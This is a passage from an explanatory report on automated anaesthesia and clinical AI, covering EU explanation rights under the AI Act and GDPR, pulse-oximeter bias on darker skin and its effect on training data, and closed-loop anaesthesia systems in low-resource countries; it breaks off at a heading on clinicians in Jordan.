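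The Commission's proposal would not necessarily end explanation duties. Gleiss Lutz notes that the Commission would have to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopted detailed rules under device law. But that is weaker than having to apply the requirements, and hospitals would have to wait for the new rules. The German Medical Association (2026) wants legislators either to delete the clause or to write the high-risk requirements and Article 26 into device law. The second option would give manufacturers a single set of rules without taking information away from doctors, so it is the better compromise if legislators do move devices.

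Parliament's health committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. The Council agreed its own position on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). On the same day, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte* warned that this position would mean fewer independent tests and lower safety requirements for AI. The association represents testing organisations, which earn money from such tests, but the tests and the AI requirements are connected, because an AI device is high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs a third-party assessment. A reform that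 exempted a sepsis adviser from that assessment would therefore also free it from the Act's high-risk duties, whichever section devices were in.

Until the two institutions agree on a final text, devices remain in Section A and the date remains 2 August 2028.

### The patient's right to an explanation

The explanations described so far are for hospitals and clinicians, but Article 86 of the AI Act gives the person affected a right to one. If a deployer relies on a high-risk system for a decision that significantly affects her, and she believes the decision has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

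The right covers only systems listed in Annex III, and medical devices as such are not on that list. The list does include systems for triage of emergency patients. It also includes certain systems for judging creditworthiness; the European Commission's *AI Act* gives the example of a citizen who is refused a loan. A patient who received too much vasopressor on a program's advice therefore cannot ask what part the AI played, at least under this article, although the loan applicant can.

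The same product can be on both lists. If the sepsis adviser's manufacturer sold a version that ranked patients arriving at an emergency department, that version would be both a medical device and a triage system, and Article 86 would apply to the ranking. Regulation 2026/1744 expressly recognises such overlaps in its rules on which assessment manufacturers must follow. Using the adviser to choose a dose for a patient already in intensive care would not be triage.

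The regulation did not postpone the part of the Act containing Article 86, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify triage systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a patient who invoked Article 86 before then would probably fail.

Doctors already have to discuss treatment with their patients, whereas banks have no such tradition with their customers, so one can defend the narrow scope. But a doctor cannot tell a patient why the adviser recommends one dose over another if the manufacturer has not told the hospital.

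### Decisions without a person

The GDPR, the European data-protection law, gives a separate right that already applies, whether or not a system counts as AI. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 entitles a person subject to such a decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Regulation 2026/1744 does not change these rights.

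The EU Court of Justice explained what this information must contain on 27 February 2025, in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, which ruled out both a complex formula and a detailed account of every step. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the material to the data-protection authority or the court, which would weigh the company's interests against hers.

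An explanation of that kind would be easy to write for the false BIS reading: "The monitor showed 70. If it had shown 50, the pump would have stayed at 100 µg/kg/min instead of going up to 140." This is more useful to most patients than the formula. But the explanation would be true even if the 70 were noise, so she would also need to know whether the signal was reliable.

It is uncertain whether the patient has this right. No person approved the increase in dose, and it affected her seriously. The hospital would argue that the anaesthetist made the decision by choosing the machine and the target, and could take over at any moment. The patient's case is stronger if the anaesthetist had no realistic chance to intervene. A court might still hesitate to treat each change of dose as a decision under Article 22, because automated decisions using health data require the patient's explicit consent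 or a specific basis in law. An unconscious emergency patient cannot consent, and a strict reading could make it unlawful to use the machine on her even if it was safer than manual control.

The sepsis adviser and the index leave the action to a doctor, so Article 22 does not normally apply to them. But in December 2023 the Court held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it. A hospital protocol that required a vasopressor whenever the index reached 85 would come close to meeting that test, while treating the score as one sign among several would not.

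The simple controller is therefore the most likely of the three products to give a patient a right to an explanation under data-protection law, even though the AI Act probably does not cover it.

| Who is owed an explanation | What they are owed | When | Products affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| US clinician using software outside device regulation | Purpose, inputs, development, test results and gaps in this patient's data | Now, before relying on the advice | A sepsis adviser for non-urgent decisions that analyses no signals |
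| US clinician using a regulated device | Directions, hazards and precautions | Now, with the product | Controller, index and most sepsis advisers |
| US public | Usually a summary of the evidence the FDA relied on | After the FDA authorises the device | The same |
| EU hospital using any medical device | Instructions, remaining risks and limits | Now, with the product | All three |
| EU hospital using a high-risk AI device | Accuracy, foreseeable risks, help in interpreting outputs, and how to oversee the system and read its logs | With new or significantly changed models from 2 August 2028 | Sepsis adviser, probably the index |
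| EU clinician supervising a high-risk AI device | Training, support, and the means to override or stop it | The same | The same |
| EU patient ranked by an emergency triage system | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | On request, in practice from 2 December 2027 | None, unless a company sells the adviser for triage |
| EU patient subject to a solely automated decision | The logic behind her own result, in plain terms | Now, on request, normally within one month | Possibly the controller |

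## Pulse oximeters that misread darker skin, and biased treatment records

An explanation of a dose can be correct even when the measurement behind the dose is wrong. The false BIS reading came from electrical noise and lasted five minutes. A pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, can read too high in the same patient for hours, and this happens more often in people with dark skin. Sedasys acted on pulse oximeter readings, and so do some ventilators.

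### How two colours of light become a percentage

The clip shines red light (660 nm) and near-infrared light (940 nm) through the finger. Blood that carries oxygen absorbs less of the red and more of the infrared than blood that does not. Each heartbeat pushes fresh arterial blood into the finger, so the light that reaches the detector dips with the pulse. The oximeter compares the size of the dip at the two wavelengths:

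R = (red pulse ÷ steady red light) ÷ (infrared pulse ÷ steady infrared light)

The oximeter converts R into a saturation using a curve the manufacturer fitted to blood samples from healthy volunteers breathing low-oxygen air. A textbook approximation is SpO2 = 110 − 25R. If the pulsing part of the signal is 1.6% of the steady part in red light and 2.0% in infrared, R is 1.6/2.0 = 0.8 and the display shows 90%.

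The effect of skin pigment doesn't cancel completely out of each fraction, although in theory it should, because melanin absorbs the same share of light throughout the heartbeat. One likely reason is that a red light-emitting diode produces a narrow band of wavelengths and melanin absorbs the shorter ones more strongly. The light that gets through is then slightly longer in wavelength, and oxygen-poor blood absorbs less of it, so the red pulse looks smaller. If it shrinks from 1.6% to 1.36%, R falls to 0.68 and the display shows 93% for the same blood. A curve fitted mostly to light-skinned volunteers will not correct for this.

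### How often low oxygen stays hidden

In 2020 Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared oximeter readings with the saturation in arterial blood samples (SaO2) taken within ten minutes. They selected readings of 92% to 96%, which would reassure many doctors, and counted how often the blood showed less than 88%:

| Readings of 92–96% | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
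| University of Michigan Hospital, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care units at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and circulation barely changed them. Race is only a rough guide to skin colour, and saturation can change within ten minutes, but neither limitation easily explains a threefold difference. According to NEJM Clinician, a larger analysis of more than 128,000 paired readings from over 26,000 patients at three US centres also found significantly more hidden low oxygen in Black patients.

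The best evidence on skin colour itself comes from *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026), a study of 903 ventilated patients in 24 English intensive care units. The researchers measured each patient's skin with a spectrophotometer, which records the colour of reflected light, and collected 11,018 paired readings from five oximeter models that the NHS had supplied to people with covid at home. For the same blood saturation, the oximeters read on average 0.6 to 1.5 points higher in a patient with typical dark skin than in one with typical light skin, depending on the model. *Skin tone corrected pulse oximetry models evaluated through reflective pulsatile Monte Carlo* gives a larger figure of 2 to 4 points, but this is the total overestimate in darker skin rather than the difference between groups.

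A difference of about one percentage point had a large effect on missed cases. When the true saturation was 92% or lower, the oximeters still showed more than 94% in 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin and 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin, depending on the model.

In an invented example, a patient's true saturation is 92% and the oximeter's random error has a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16% of readings will be above 94% if the oximeter is unbiased, and about 40% if it reads 1.5 points too high on average.

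All five models that Martin and colleagues studied read too low at high saturations, so the upward shift in darker skin made them more accurate there, and patients with darker skin had fewer false alarms. They therefore reject the view that oximeters simply work worse on dark skin. The model also mattered a great deal, since the best one missed a smaller share of cases in dark skin than the worst one missed in light skin.

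These were inexpensive home devices, so the figures may not apply to hospital monitors, for which there is less evidence. Martin and colleagues cite a study of 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand that found no effect of skin tone, and another of 394 intensive-care patients that found one. Both used subjective judgements of skin colour. A third study measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer and found that a hospital-grade oximeter considerably overestimated oxygen saturation in patients with darker skin, but it had only 12 patients.

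### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The international standard for oximeters requires readings from only ten people and does not mention skin tone. It measures accuracy with a single figure, ARMS, which is the root mean square difference between SpO2 and SaO2. ARMS combines bias and random error. In the invented example, the bias raises ARMS only from 2.0 to 2.5 points. Both would meet the 3-point limit that the FDA has used for fingertip sensors, although the biased oximeter misses more than twice as many cases as the other.

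The FDA has recommended testing on a range of skin tones since 2013, but few manufacturers have reported doing so. Sleep Review describes a Johns Hopkins study in which only 25% of clearance summaries since 2016 contained any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour. Some companies may have done the tests without mentioning them in the summary, but a buyer could not know that.

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, a January 2025 draft, recommends much more testing. Manufacturers would test at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and collect at least 3,000 paired readings. If an oximeter performed comparably across the groups, its manufacturer could state this on the label, and the FDA would publish a list of such models.

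The draft is still not in force. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that in October 2026 the FDA put the final version among its second-tier priorities for the next 12 months. Even the final version would not be legally binding.

The draft's pass mark may also be too generous. Martin and colleagues point out that it would accept a difference in bias of 1.5 points across a wide range of skin tones. That is the upper end of what they found in oximeters that missed many more cases in darker skin. Michael Lipnick and other researchers called the draft a great step forward but warned of unintended harm, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. One plausible harm is that larger studies could raise prices for hospitals that already have too few oximeters.

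Some companies already advertise improved products. Medtronic has FDA clearance for a processor meant to give more consistent readings across skin tones. According to Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, Philips offers a clip with an ARMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That is a good figure, but ARMS can obscure bias, so a hospital should also ask for the bias in each skin-tone group.

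### A 3-point error in an automated system

Suppose Sedasys is sedating a patient for a colonoscopy and the oximeter reads 3 points high. Such an error is plausible. The machine's specification gave an accuracy of ±2 points, or ±3 with movement or poor circulation, and the FDA file lists a check of the oximeter's accuracy in 11 people.

The patient's true saturation falls to 90%, but the display shows 93%. The yellow alarm, set at 92%, does not sound, and the propofol continues. At 75 µg/kg/min, an 80 kg patient receives another 6 mg every minute. He does have some protection, because the oxygen flow has already gone up and a separate sensor would detect if he stopped breathing. But every response to his saturation comes 3 points late:

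| Response | SpO2 on the display | True saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen rises to 8 L/min | Below 96% | Below 93% |
| Propofol pauses | 92% or below | 89% or below |
| Oxygen rises to 12 L/min | 88% or below | 85% or below |
| Propofol stops until staff restart it | 85% or below | 82% or below |

The pause also ends too early, because the infusion restarts once the display rises above 92%, when the true saturation is barely above 89%.

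The FDA guidance on closed-loop devices includes ventilators that continuously adjust the oxygen supply in response to SpO2. If the target is 94%, such a controller will reduce the oxygen until the display shows 94% and hold it there, which leaves this patient's true saturation at 91%. An integral term doesn't help, because it removes the difference between the reading and the target, not the error in the reading. The hospital's records would still show him within the target range nearly all the time.

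The error can also go unnoticed in a trial's results. The main outcome in the Sedasys trial was based on time with an oximeter reading below 90%, so a minute at a true saturation of 88% did not count if the display showed 91%. Random allocation still makes the comparison between Sedasys and midazolam roughly fair. But the FDA's finding that race did not affect this outcome is weak reassurance, because oximeter readings alone cannot show whether the oximeter is biased.

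### How unequal treatment enters the records

Wrong oximeter readings lead to different treatment, which then enters the patient records. Eric Gottlieb and colleagues (2022) studied 3,069 intensive-care patients at the Boston hospital whose records were used to train the AI Clinician. Asian, Black and Hispanic patients received less extra oxygen than White patients, and differences in oximeter accuracy appeared to account for this. A program trained on those records to set oxygen levels could learn to give the same groups less oxygen.

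Some differences in treatment are unrelated to sensors. Using data from a US trial in patients with severe lung failure, Mari Armstrong-Hough and colleagues (2024) found that Hispanic patients had about five times the odds of deep sedation on a given day compared with non-Hispanic White patients, though the confidence interval was wide (about 2 to 12). Across all their trial patients, hospitals that had enrolled any Hispanic patients used deep sedation on 86% of days on the ventilator, compared with 66% at other hospitals, so part of the difference may come from where people are treated.

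Language may explain another part, because staff can't calm a frightened patient by talking if the patient doesn't understand them. At the Mayo Clinic, Amelia Barwise and colleagues (2018) found that intensive-care patients with limited English had 36% higher odds of physical restraint after adjustment for severity of illness and other factors. The clearest evidence on pain relief comes from emergency departments, where Mark Pletcher and colleagues (2008) found that US doctors gave opioids at 31% of White patients' visits for pain and 23% of Black patients' visits between 1993 and 2005. These studies can't rule out every difference in medical need, and the emergency-department data are old, but unequal treatment is a more plausible explanation than unrecorded needs that happen to differ between the groups.

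A program trained to imitate clinicians can make such a difference worse. Suppose Spanish speakers receive deep sedation 60% of the time and equally agitated English speakers receive it 40% of the time. A program that recommends the most common choice for each group will recommend deep sedation for every Spanish speaker and for no English speaker. Removing language from the data may not prevent this, because the program can pick up the pattern from the hospital, the postcode or a lack of recorded pain scores.

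Reinforcement learning can depart from what clinicians did, but it still relies on their records to learn which treatments worked. Romero-Hernández and Camara's sedation policies lost reward in proportion to reported pain. If a patient's pain is 6 out of 10 but a nurse who shares no language with him records a 3, the policy loses 0.3 instead of 0.6 (with the pain weight w₁ set to 1), so an inadequate dose of pain relief looks half as bad as it was.

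de Lazzaro and colleagues raise the concern that training data may not adequately represent some groups. Collecting more records helps with that, but not with unequal treatment. A hospital could have thousands of Spanish-speaking patients in its database and still teach a program to sedate them too deeply.

### Patients missing from the evidence

The Sedasys trial excluded people with a body mass index of 35 or more, people with diagnosed sleep apnoea, and people whose primary language was not English. Obesity and sleep apnoea make a sedated patient's airway more likely to close, and it is sensible not to begin with the riskiest patients. The trial required English because patients had to understand a consent form and fill in a satisfaction survey.

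The language rule excluded people whom the machine might have served badly. A patient who did not understand its recorded voice might have responded late, and the machine could then have treated him as more sedated than he was and limited any increase in his dose. A clinician judging his responsiveness would also have needed some shared language. The trial could not show how often such limits would leave a patient in pain.

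The FDA concluded that the participants adequately represented healthy and mildly ill patients having these procedures. It approved Sedasys for such adults but did not include the main trial's language, weight or sleep-apnoea limits in the indication or contraindications. A clinic could therefore read the approval as covering people whom the trial had excluded.

The word "diagnosed" in the exclusion leaves another gap. Sleep studies often use an oximeter to decide which pauses in breathing count. In a study by Mass General Brigham, oxygen-based scoring identified about 20% fewer breathing events in Black than in White participants, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026). Black patients are therefore more likely to have sleep apnoea that is undiagnosed or rated as mild. The exclusion would protect them less well, and during sedation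 the same kind of sensor could again show their oxygen as higher than it is.

### Remedies and their costs

A better sensor is the most attractive remedy because it corrects the reading before any person or program uses it and doesn't require staff to classify patients by colour. Engineers are working on formulas that correct for skin tone, but the device must then measure skin tone reliably. Replacing every oximeter would be expensive and slow. But hospitals may not have to wait for new designs. The FDA expects some models already on sale to meet its proposed criteria, and the large differences between the English models suggest that careful buying could help a lot.

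Testing oximeters separately by skin tone helps hospitals choose which models to buy, but it costs more. Tests on healthy volunteers also cannot reproduce the conditions of intensive care, where poor circulation can increase the bias from skin tone. Vasopressors can reduce blood flow to the fingers, so readings may be less reliable in patients on high doses, when accuracy is especially important. Hospitals therefore also need to check the readings in their own patients.

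Group-specific thresholds are easy to introduce but hard to defend. A hospital could move the yellow alarm from 92% to 95% for patients with dark skin. But if one such patient's oximeter was accurate, the machine would keep pausing his propofol at a saturation that needs no treatment, and he might wake in discomfort. Martin and colleagues say that no single clinical rule follows from their results, because the error depends on the model, the skin tone and the saturation. A rule based on race would be even cruder than one based on skin tone.

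It is better to correct for the individual patient where possible. Many patients in intensive care or major surgery have a catheter in an artery, so staff can compare the oxygen saturation of a blood sample with the oximeter reading and adjust the controller's target by the difference. They would have to repeat the comparison because the difference may change as the patient's circulation changes. This method would not help a colonoscopy patient, who has no such catheter.

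Before releasing a program trained on treatment records, developers can compare its recommendations for similar patients who differ in ethnicity or language. This requires data that some patients may not want to give. It also requires a clinical standard, because equal rates are not necessarily good ones. In the invented example, recommending deep sedation for 60% of both groups would remove the difference by treating the English speakers worse. A more sensible aim is the lightest sedation that keeps each patient safe and comfortable, with interpreters to help staff score pain and agitation.

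### Who could notice

An anaesthetist who sees 93% on a pulse oximeter has little reason to doubt it. Even if a blood sample shows 90%, the 3-point gap could be random error. A nurse who deeply sedates one agitated patient cannot tell from that case whether her unit does so more often when patients speak no English. Both are accountable for the care they give, but it would be unfair to blame them for missing a pattern that appears only across hundreds of patients.

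A hospital can check for the oximeter's error because its laboratory already measures oxygen saturation in arterial blood. If the true rates of hidden low oxygen matched those in Michigan, 11.7% in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients, the hospital would need one suitable pair of oximeter and blood readings from about 170 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large hospital could collect these from existing records. A small one, or one with few dark-skinned patients, would have to pool its data with others. Patients who have arterial blood samples taken are sicker than average, so the result might not apply to everyone.

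The manufacturer can check for this bias earlier than any one hospital can, and across more models and patients. It cannot plausibly call the problem unforeseeable, since researchers first reported it nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief. A company that connects an oximeter to a pump or ventilator should know the sensor's bias by skin tone before it sets an alarm or a target. Similarly, the developer of a learned program holds the training records and can run the program on thousands of patients before any hospital uses it.

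Regulators can compare products and require results by group, but they depend on the data that manufacturers and hospitals collect. A controller's log normally contains the SpO2 and the dose, which are not enough to show that the oximeter misread. Someone has to link them to the blood results and to a measurement of skin tone, which most hospitals do not record.

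## Automated anaesthesia where staff, power and supplies are short

Many people have surgery without a pulse oximeter, and many who need surgery never get it. *The Task‐Sharing Path to Safe and Accessible Anaesthesia Care in India* cites the Lancet Commission on Global Surgery's estimate that the world needs another 143 million operations a year, and calls the lack of safe anaesthesia a key barrier. A machine that did part of an anaesthetist's work would in theory be most useful where there are fewest anaesthetists. But it would need electricity, oxygen, disposable electrodes and repairs, which tend to be scarce in the same places.

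### How large the gaps are

*The Global Anesthesia Workforce Survey* (2024) collected figures from 172 countries between 2021 and 2023 and found 8.8 anaesthesia providers per 100,000 people worldwide. The survey's working notebook, *Global Anestehsia Workforce Analysis*, breaks the number down by country income:

| Country income | Physicians per 100,000 | Nurses and other non-physicians | All providers |
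|---|---|---|---|
| High | 16.1 | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| Upper-middle | 7.5 | 1.9 | 9.4 |
| Lower-middle | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| Low | 0.3 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The richest countries have 12 times as many anaesthesia providers per head as the poorest, and more than 50 times as many physician anaesthetists. In low-income countries, 86% of providers are not physicians.

Individual national counts should be read with caution. The notebook lists 4,606 providers in Japan, down from 12,208 in the previous survey, whereas PMDA put the number of anaesthetists there at about 11,700. The drop more likely reflects a change in whom the Japanese respondents counted than a collapse in the workforce. Errors of that size would matter for a single country, but they could not explain a twelvefold gap between income groups.

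Averages also hide differences within countries. Most of South Africa's specialists work in cities, according to *The profile of the Diploma in Anaesthesia in South Africa*. *Assessment of anesthesia capacity for children in Somaliland* reports that Somaliland had three anaesthesiologists in 2017 and that only two of its regions had any.

The best-known estimate, by Funk and colleagues in 2010, is that about 77,700 operating rooms, 19% of the world's total, had no oximeter. Lifebox, a charity that supplies low-cost monitors, has since distributed tens of thousands. Capnographs, which measure exhaled carbon dioxide and show whether a breathing tube is in the windpipe, are often harder to find. Lu-Boettcher and McQueen (2026), in *Perioperative Safety and Quality in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, cite a large Cambodian hospital system that used oximeters routinely but lacked capnographs.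 When eight hospitals in Malawi received capnographs, anaesthesia staff reported recognising 44 misplaced breathing tubes in the first six months (Jooste and colleagues, 2019).

Intensive care is even scarcer. Ma and Vervoort (2020) found at least 96 countries and territories with fewer than five intensive-care beds per 100,000 people. In 2023 the African Critical Illness Outcomes Study examined nearly 20,000 hospital patients in 22 countries. About 69% of the critically ill were on general wards, and only 48% of patients with respiratory failure were receiving oxygen. In 2025 a Lancet Global Health commission estimated that fewer than one in three people in low- and middle-income countries who need oxygen for surgery or an acute illness get it. The World Health Organization and its partners reported in 2023 that half of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa had unreliable power.

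### The closed-loop system from Chandigarh

Some of this technology comes from outside rich countries. Goverdhan Puri and colleagues at a teaching hospital in Chandigarh, in northern India, developed the Closed-Loop Anaesthesia Delivery System (CLADS), which has an Indian patent number from 2003. It gives propofol to hold the BIS at 50.

The controller starts from the known relation between propofol infusion rates and BIS. According to *Robotic Anesthesia*, it adjusts the rate using the distance from the target, the time since the infusion began, and the delays in the monitor and in the drug's effect. If the BIS is still 60 shortly after a rate increase, CLADS can allow for propofol that has not yet acted. A controller that ignored the delays might raise the rate again and overshoot. CLADS works with an ordinary automated syringe pump and does not need a target-controlled pump, which has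 a built-in model of how the body handles the drug.

In an early open-heart surgery trial with only 22 patients in each group, CLADS gave less propofol at the start and overshot the target less, and its patients had less hypotension. A larger trial, *A Multicenter Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia Delivery System* (2016), randomised adults having major surgery at six Indian sites to CLADS or manual control. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* gives the total as 242 patients. CLADS kept the BIS within 10 points of the target about 81% of the time, compared with about 55% for manual control.

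That lead of 26 percentage points is larger than the 17.6 points in the 2026 pooled analysis of closed-loop hypnotics. CLADS may be an unusually good controller, but the manual result was also low, which left CLADS more room to improve on the anaesthetists. If automation helps most where manual control is least precise, that would favour using it where staff are less experienced. The trial did not test this, because it compared CLADS with manual control in hospitals that had anaesthetists.

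In 2012 Puri and colleagues reported using CLADS in Leh, a Himalayan town 3,505 metres above sea level. Intravenous anaesthesia has an advantage there because propofol's dose does not depend on air pressure. An anaesthetic gas acts according to its pressure, and a 2% concentration exerts about a third less pressure at that height than at sea level. The study was small, but it showed that the system could work outside a large city hospital, though not that it could work without an anaesthetist.

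More than twenty years after the patent application, CLADS still appears mainly in research. *Variations in Electrocortical Activity due to Surgical Incision in Anaesthetized Cardiac Patients* used it to run anaesthesia for a brain-wave study. The BIS monitor in that study was made in Massachusetts, so the Indian system relied on an imported sensor. A trial entry on Syfrah describes a comparison of CLADS with target-controlled infusion in 160 patients. Another, on Decentrialz, describes a pilot trial of a newer version that combines the depth monitor, blood-pressure monitor, controller and pump in one compact unit. A single unit would suit a small hospital better than separate devices and cables, but no published evidence shows district hospitals using either version routinely.

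China has had a similar start. In *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2015) tested a system on 180 patients at three medical centres. A company in Guangxi designed the system, and the researchers worked at university hospitals in Beijing, Shanghai and Wuhan. Middle-income countries can evidently invent and test these machines, but so far the machines have gone to hospitals that already had anaesthetists.

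### What one automated operation uses up

The table below assumes a 60 kg patient, a two-hour operation, a starting dose of 2 mg/kg of propofol and then 6 mg/kg/h.

| Item | Needed for one case | Known price |
|---|---|---|
| Controller and pump | Both, throughout | No public price for CLADS; up to $200,000 for Sedasys |
| Brain-activity sensor | Monitor, plus a new electrode strip | About £15 a strip in 2012 guidance from NICE, which advises the NHS |
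| Propofol | 840 mg, or five 20 ml vials | Varies by country and supplier |
| Oximeter | One, reusable | About $250 from Lifebox |
| Oxygen | 240 litres at 2 L/min | Depends on cylinders, piped supply or a concentrator |
| Electricity | Roughly 0.2 kWh if the devices draw 100 watts | Small if the grid works, much more from a generator |
| Maintenance | Batteries, calibration, spare parts and a technician | Depends on the contract, if there is one |

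At these prices, a hospital doing 500 such operations a year would spend £7,500 on electrode strips alone, enough to buy more than 30 Lifebox oximeters. Staff might reuse the strips to save money, but worn electrodes make poor contact with the skin, which can produce the kind of noisy signal that led to the overdose in the false-BIS case. Saving leftover propofol is also risky because bacteria grow easily in it.

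Power cuts matter more than the cost of electricity. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes a backup battery in Sedasys that let staff end a procedure during a power cut. That is enough for a colonoscopy, but not for an operation that a surgeon cannot safely stop halfway. The machine could also require 12 litres of oxygen a minute, while many oxygen concentrators in smaller hospitals produce only 5 or 10.

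Repairs may be the hardest to secure. Perry and Malkin (2011) examined inventories of about 112,000 pieces of medical equipment in 16 poorer countries and found 38% out of service. They blamed a lack of training, poor equipment management and weak infrastructure. A broken controller does not endanger anyone if staff can still give the anaesthetic by hand, but they may lose that skill after years of relying on the machine.

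### A rule that requires the missing person

The FDA required an anaesthesia professional on site when Sedasys was used because the machine could not rescue a patient whose breathing failed. The same rule would prohibit its use in a district hospital with no anaesthesia professional.

The number of hospitals a staffing rule would exclude depends on whether non-physicians qualify. The FDA wanted someone trained in general anaesthesia, who did not have to be a physician. Uganda has only 0.2 physician anaesthesia providers per 100,000 people, but *Anaesthetic practices at Gulu Regional Referral Hospital in Northern Uganda* also reports 430 nurse anaesthetists and other non-physicians with a diploma in anaesthesia. Many Ugandan hospitals could therefore meet a rule based on training, though few could meet one that required a physician.

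The rule would be hardest to justify where untrained people already give anaesthetics. A study of Indian primary care, *Access and barriers to safe anesthesia in primary health care settings*, found functional anaesthesia services in 38.5% of primary health centres. Medical officers, who have the least formal training, gave 66.6% of the anaesthetics. If these centres were barred from using automated pumps, medical officers would still give anaesthetics, but might control the dose less well.

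Supporters of a looser rule therefore want regulators to compare the machine with the care that patients now receive. Opponents fear that governments will treat the machine as a substitute for training staff. An invented example shows how both can be right. A region performs 10,000 operations a year, and anaesthesia causes 20 deaths a year with untrained staff, 12 if they use the machine, and 4 with trained providers. Trained providers arrive after three years without the machine, but after six with it, because the health ministry feels less urgency.

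| | Years before trained providers | Years after | Deaths over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | 3 × 20 | 7 × 4 | 88 |
| Machine | 6 × 12 | 4 × 4 | 88 |

The three-year delay cancels the whole benefit, so the machine would be worthwhile only with a shorter delay and harmful with a longer one. Training can also progress faster than people expect. Lu-Boettcher and McQueen report that, after adopting a national plan, Tanzania increased its number of specialist surgeons, obstetricians and anaesthesia professionals fourfold, from 0.46 per 100,000 people in 2017 to 1.96 in 2024, although that is still very few.

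A propofol controller is also probably not the right machine for such hospitals. They often use ketamine, which usually preserves breathing and blood pressure better than propofol. Ketamine can raise the BIS while the patient is deeply anaesthetised, so a controller guided by BIS cannot simply switch to it. In a study of 11,422 surgical patients in Africa, cited by Lu-Boettcher and McQueen, a third of the operations were caesareans. Doctors commonly do these with the mother awake under a spinal anaesthetic, which does not require an automated propofol pump.

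Giri and colleagues suggest remote supervision, in which an anaesthetist in a city watches the readings and advises local staff. They acknowledge that many such systems need fast connections and a lot of money. A remote anaesthetist could help by spotting a false BIS reading or telling a nurse to reduce the dose, but could not hold open an airway. If the connection failed, the nurse would have no supervision.

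A reasonable rule would require someone in the room who can ventilate a patient with a bag and mask, whatever their job title, along with an oximeter, reliable oxygen and a way to finish the operation if the power fails. Under those conditions, a lower staffing standard than the FDA's could be fair to patients whose alternative is worse. If nobody present can ventilate, a device that gives propofol should not be in the room. The looser rule would also need a trial against local practice, with a trained rescuer provided by the investigators. That trial would probably need thousands of patients, as did the planned Sedasys study, which was meant to show with 99% confidence that anaesthesia professionals had to rescue no more than 1 in 1,000.

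### Models trained on other countries' patients

Programs that learn from records raise a further problem, because few countries have suitable intensive-care data to share. The AI Clinician's developers used only American records. The other large public databases researchers have relied on come from Switzerland and the Netherlands. Celi and colleagues (2022) found that over half of the datasets behind clinical AI papers published in 2019 came from the United States or China.

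Accuracy falls even when a model moves between rich countries. Moor and colleagues (2023) trained models to predict sepsis using intensive-care records from the United States, Switzerland and the Netherlands. The average AUC was 0.85 in the database used for training and 0.76 in others. Rockenschaub and colleagues (2024) ran similar tests on models that predict death, kidney injury and sepsis, and found that the AUC dropped by up to 0.20 at new hospitals. Training on several databases at once reduced the loss.

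Fewer tests have been done in poorer countries. Yang and colleagues (2024) applied covid-detection models trained in British hospitals in Vietnam. The models did worse there, but retraining them with some Vietnamese data helped. Retraining requires local records in a usable form, which a hospital with paper charts does not have.

The AI Clinician relies partly on laboratory results, so missing tests can also distort its recommendations. Suppose a hospital cannot measure lactate and the program substitutes a normal value of 1.5 mmol/L. If the patient's true level is 6 mmol/L, the program could group him with much healthier patients and recommend too little treatment.

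A closed-loop controller with a fixed formula may work better in a new setting than a learned table of doses, because it measures how each patient responds and corrects the dose. If local patients need less propofol than the designers expected, the BIS falls and the pump slows down, whereas the table would not adjust unless somebody retrained it. The controller works only if its sensor is accurate in those patients, and some sensors, such as oximeters, are less reliable in darker skin.

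### Unequal testing inside a rich country

American hospitals also differ in their ability to check the software they use. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals, 65% of which used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. Such testing was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to larger systems or built their own models.

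The US health department's analysis of the 2024 survey gave higher figures, 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias, though the two analyses may have counted differently. It was also less common for independent hospitals to use predictive models (37%, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems). The surveys relied on hospitals' own reports and did not examine how good the tests were, so a hospital could truthfully report checking for bias after looking at one model once.

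The difference matters because a small hospital may buy the same model as a university hospital but serve very different patients. Its patients then depend on tests done elsewhere. The hospital could share the testing with neighbouring hospitals, or the manufacturer could test the model on the hospital's data, although someone independent should check the result.

### What clinicians in Jordan fear

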